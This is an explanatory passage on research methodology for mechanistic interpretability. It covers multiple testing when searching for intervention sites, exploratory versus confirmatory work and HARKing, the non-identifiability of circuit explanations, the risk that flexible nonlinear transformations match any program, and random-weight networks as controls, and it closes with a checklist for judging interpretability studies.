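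If the chosen site fails its retest, trying the runner-up on the same 1,000 swaps makes a pass less convincing, because each attempt adds another chance of a false pass. If a useless site reaches the pass mark 5% of the time, five such attempts have a 23% chance of at least one false pass. Templates make it easy to generate another 1,000 swaps for the runner-up.

Testing on new swaps guards only against chance results. If a swap works because the larger number always comes first in the template, it will work just as well on new sentences from the same template. The plan is therefore to hold back whole templates.

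### Exploring freely or testing early

Researchers differ on how early to commit to a hypothesis. In *How I Think About My Research Process*, Nanda explores freely at first and relies on sceptical habits later, such as looking for alternative explanations, building strong baselines and checking for bugs. He says these habits take constant effort. To design a test, he imagines a world in which the hypothesis is true and looks for consequences he could check. The other approach, closer to Platt's, is to write down rival hypotheses at the start and try to exclude them one by one.

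The Othello studies show the risk of committing to a hypothesis early. A researcher who tested whether the network represents the board linearly, with squares labelled black or white, would have rejected linear representation after a fair and well-planned test, when only the labels were wrong. The risk of committing late is that the researcher makes dozens of small choices first, such as which template to drop or how to define a variable, and afterwards can't say how many depended on the results.

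The statistician John Tukey (1980) argued in *We Need Both Exploratory and Confirmatory* that ideas come from earlier exploration more often than from sudden inspiration, and that confirmatory work on important questions can need very careful planning. In *HARKing*, the psychologist Norbert Kerr (1998) warned about one way of confusing the two kinds of work: presenting a hypothesis that came from the results as if it had come before them. He called this HARKing, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known", and cited surveys suggesting that at least some forms of it are common and that many scientists disapprove of them.

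Tukey's advice is compatible with Kerr's objection. A researcher who sweeps 320 sites, reports the sweep and then retests the best site has followed Tukey without doing anything Kerr objects to. The researcher would be HARKing if they instead reported layer 20 as the site the account had predicted all along, with the error bar for a single test.

Researchers disagree over whether it matters when a hypothesis was written down. Rubin, in *The Costs of HARKing*, examines twelve harms that Kerr attributed to HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known). He argues that in each case Kerr misconceived the harm, blamed HARKing for something with other causes, lacked evidence, or overlooked the protection that peer review and open data provide. Gelman (2025), in *"Exploratory data analysis" and "confirmatory data analysis" are the same thing*, objects to dividing exploratory from confirmatory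 analysis because he sees both an exploratory graph and a p-value as ways of checking a model against data.

Rubin has a point about the 320-site example. When the hypothesis was formed matters there only because a hypothesis chosen after seeing the results can hide the number of attempts, and a reader who knows about all 320 sites can allow for them. But nobody counts the discarded plots and redefined variables, so readers can't correct for those. A test on fresh data avoids this problem because readers can interpret it without knowing how many attempts came before.

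Fresh data are also much easier to get here than in psychology, where a new sample means recruiting new participants. Generating 1,000 more swaps from templates takes only a little computing time. For template tasks, then, it makes sense to explore with few rules and run a strict test on fresh data at the end. A researcher working with a few hundred sentences of natural text can't generate more, and should set some aside before looking at any of them.

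### Several explanations can pass the same test

If two accounts both pass a test, we can't use it to choose between them, even if we planned it carefully and used fresh data. Statisticians call a problem identifiable if the data can determine a single answer. Méloux and colleagues checked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable, using networks small enough to test every possibility.

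The researchers also searched in the opposite direction on their XOR network, which two programs fitted in 159 ways. They listed every circuit, meaning a subset of the neurons and connections, and ran each one with the rest of the network removed. 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly. The researchers then looked for logic gates that matched the neurons in each of these circuits, and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. This gives more than 45,000 explanations for a network with six hidden neurons.

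The number grew with the size of the network. These are the median counts for networks trained on a single logic gate:

| Neurons per hidden layer | Circuits with interpretations | Programs matched by swaps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match in the search that used swaps, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

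Toy networks may exaggerate the problem because their tasks are so simple, although the growth with size counts against this. A logic gate has only four possible inputs apart from added noise, so there are just 16 ordered pairs of base and source on which a wrong account could fail. Three-number addition with numbers from 1 to 10 has a million pairs. Consistent with this, the number of explanations fell when Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several gates at once, though only up to four gates. Nobody has counted the explanations for a large language model, where doing so isn't feasible.

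Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one explanation for their networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on the field's statistics, shows why with an example. A network copies its input X to two units, A and B, and answers "A or B". Switching off either unit alone leaves the answers correct. Because the units are interchangeable, "the network uses A" and "the network uses B" are equally simple, so we can't use simplicity to choose between them.

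A richer set of interventions can distinguish these accounts. If X is 0 and we set B to 1, the network answers 1. The account that uses only A predicts 0, so this result rules it out. The reverse swap rules out the account that uses only B, leaving only the account that uses both units. The same approach works in a larger experiment. An account that places a variable at one site implies that swaps at certain other sites have no effect, so the plan should include some of those swaps.

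Having several surviving accounts is a problem for some purposes but not others. Two accounts that predict the model's behaviour equally well are equally useful for controlling it. But a rival account that passes the same test is a serious objection to the claim that Qwen subtracts the numbers before it processes the units.

### A map that can match anything

DAS learns a linear rotation, so it can't bend or fold the space. Networks may hold some variables in a curved form, so researchers have good reason to use a more flexible transformation, as long as it is reversible.

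Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a limit on the transformation, the test cannot distinguish between programs that solve the task. For any such program and any network that also solves the task, some transformation gives an IIA of 100%. The proof's most important assumptions are that different inputs always lead to different states in every layer, and that every possible answer can be reached from every layer. Large networks seem to come close to meeting both in practice.

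The proof assumes that no two inputs share a state. Each state then identifies its input, so the transformation can work like a lookup table. A swap combines coordinates from two inputs in a way the network would not produce on its own. The transformation can map that combination to any state, including one that makes the network give the answer the program predicts. In that case, the transformation computes the answer and the network only outputs it.

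A proof that such a transformation exists doesn't mean that training will find it, so Sutter and colleagues also tested this. They used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on indirect object identification, the names task that MIB also includes. Their program has one variable, which records whether the names repeat in the same order or in reverse. A flexible transformation reached an IIA of 100% in models with random weights, which can't do the task. On a simpler task, it reached over 80% in small networks with random weights.

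One program for the simpler task, which stores a copy of the first input, stayed at around 50% with every transformation. The flexible transformation could memorise the right answers for this program with only 1,000 training swaps, but not with 1.28 million.

There are three good replies to this result, and Sutter and colleagues supply evidence for all of them. One is to restrict the transformation to linear ones, as DAS does. They tested this on a task where two different programs give the same answers, because "(A and B) or (B and C)" is equivalent to "B and (A or C)". They trained one network to follow each program, so they knew which account was right:

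| Network trained to follow | Linear, right program | Linear, wrong program | Flexible, wrong program |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A and B) or (B and C) | about 1.00 | about 0.75 | close to 1.00 |
| B and (A or C) | about 1.00 | about 0.65 | 1.00 |

The linear search identified the right program both times, while the flexible search couldn't distinguish it from the wrong one. But the wrong program scored up to 0.75, so a researcher who had tested only that program, with a pass mark of 0.70, would have accepted it.

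A restricted search will miss a variable that the network encodes nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues recommend the restriction when there is reason to think the variable is encoded linearly, but admit that they can't justify this preference formally.

Another reply is to compare the trained network with a randomly initialised one. In the largest Pythia model, linear transformations came close to a perfect score only once the model had learned the task, while the most flexible ones scored near 100% from the start. Because the flexible transformations scored that high before training, their scores can't be evidence of something the model learned.

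The third is to test on new inputs. In the main experiment, the training and test data shared names but no sentences. When the researchers used different names for training and testing, the flexible transformation no longer worked on the random network, which exposed a false match that new sentences alone had not. On the trained network, the flexible transformation still scored 100%, and the linear one did reasonably well.

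### Random networks as a control

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study that scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found areas of the brain that seemed to respond. It tested many small regions without correcting for their number, so some passed the test by chance, as in the sweep of 320 sites.

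A random network can play the part of the salmon. The researcher runs the same analysis on copies of the network with random weights and counts how often they do as well as the trained one:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{random copies that score at least as well}}{1 + \text{random copies tried}}$$

With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, which is just enough to pass the usual 5% threshold if no copy matches the trained network. For a swap experiment, each copy has to go through the whole procedure, including training the rotation and choosing the best site, because otherwise the search would improve only the trained network's result.

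The paper applied this test to probes, using 100 random copies each time:

| What the probe reads | Network | Compared with guessing or a majority guess | Compared with random copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT | Better in every layer | No clear difference in any layer |
| Parts of speech | BERT | Better | Better only in the middle layers |
| Latitude and longitude of places | Pythia-160M | Better even before the first layer | Better in the last layers |

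If the threshold was 5%, then in every layer at least five of the 100 random copies did as well as the trained network or better on film reviews.

BERT may still hold information about sentiment. Words such as "awful" reveal the sentiment, and a random network passes much of that information on. For the place names, a probe on the input vectors alone had an R² of about 0.45. The trained layers raised this slightly, while random layers reduced it to about 0.38. Only the increase over the random copies can be attributed to the trained layers.

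These experiments concern probes, and the paper's case against swaps rests on other studies, including those by Sutter and Méloux. A fully random network can also be too easy to beat in a swap experiment. If it gives nearly the same answer to every input, most swaps will leave its answer unchanged, and it will score no better than if the swaps had no effect. Randomising a single block of layers, or using an early training checkpoint, gives a baseline that is harder to beat. Shuffling the program's predictions instead tests whether the search could have fitted any program.

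Besides using random copies, a researcher could check whether the chosen site beats randomly chosen ones on fresh swaps. This would adapt the approach in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, where Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) compare a proposed circuit with random circuits from the same network.

The Dead Salmons paper exempts exploratory work from these demands, because such work is meant to produce hypotheses. A first sweep can skip the 100 random copies, but a published claim about layer 20 needs some control of this kind.

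### A checklist for someone else's study

If one of these questions is unanswered, the result may still be correct, but there is reason to treat it as tentative.

- How accurate is the model on the task, and what would guessing score?
- Which rival accounts did the researchers test, and on what share of the input pairs do the accounts disagree?
- How many sites, subspace sizes and training runs did they try, and is the headline score the best or the average?
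- Did the final test use words and templates that played no part in the search?
- What would a swap score if it did nothing, or if it copied the source's answer?
- What does the same method score on a network with random weights?
- Is the transformation linear, and if not, what limits it?
- Which result would have made the researchers reject their account, and did they say so before the test?
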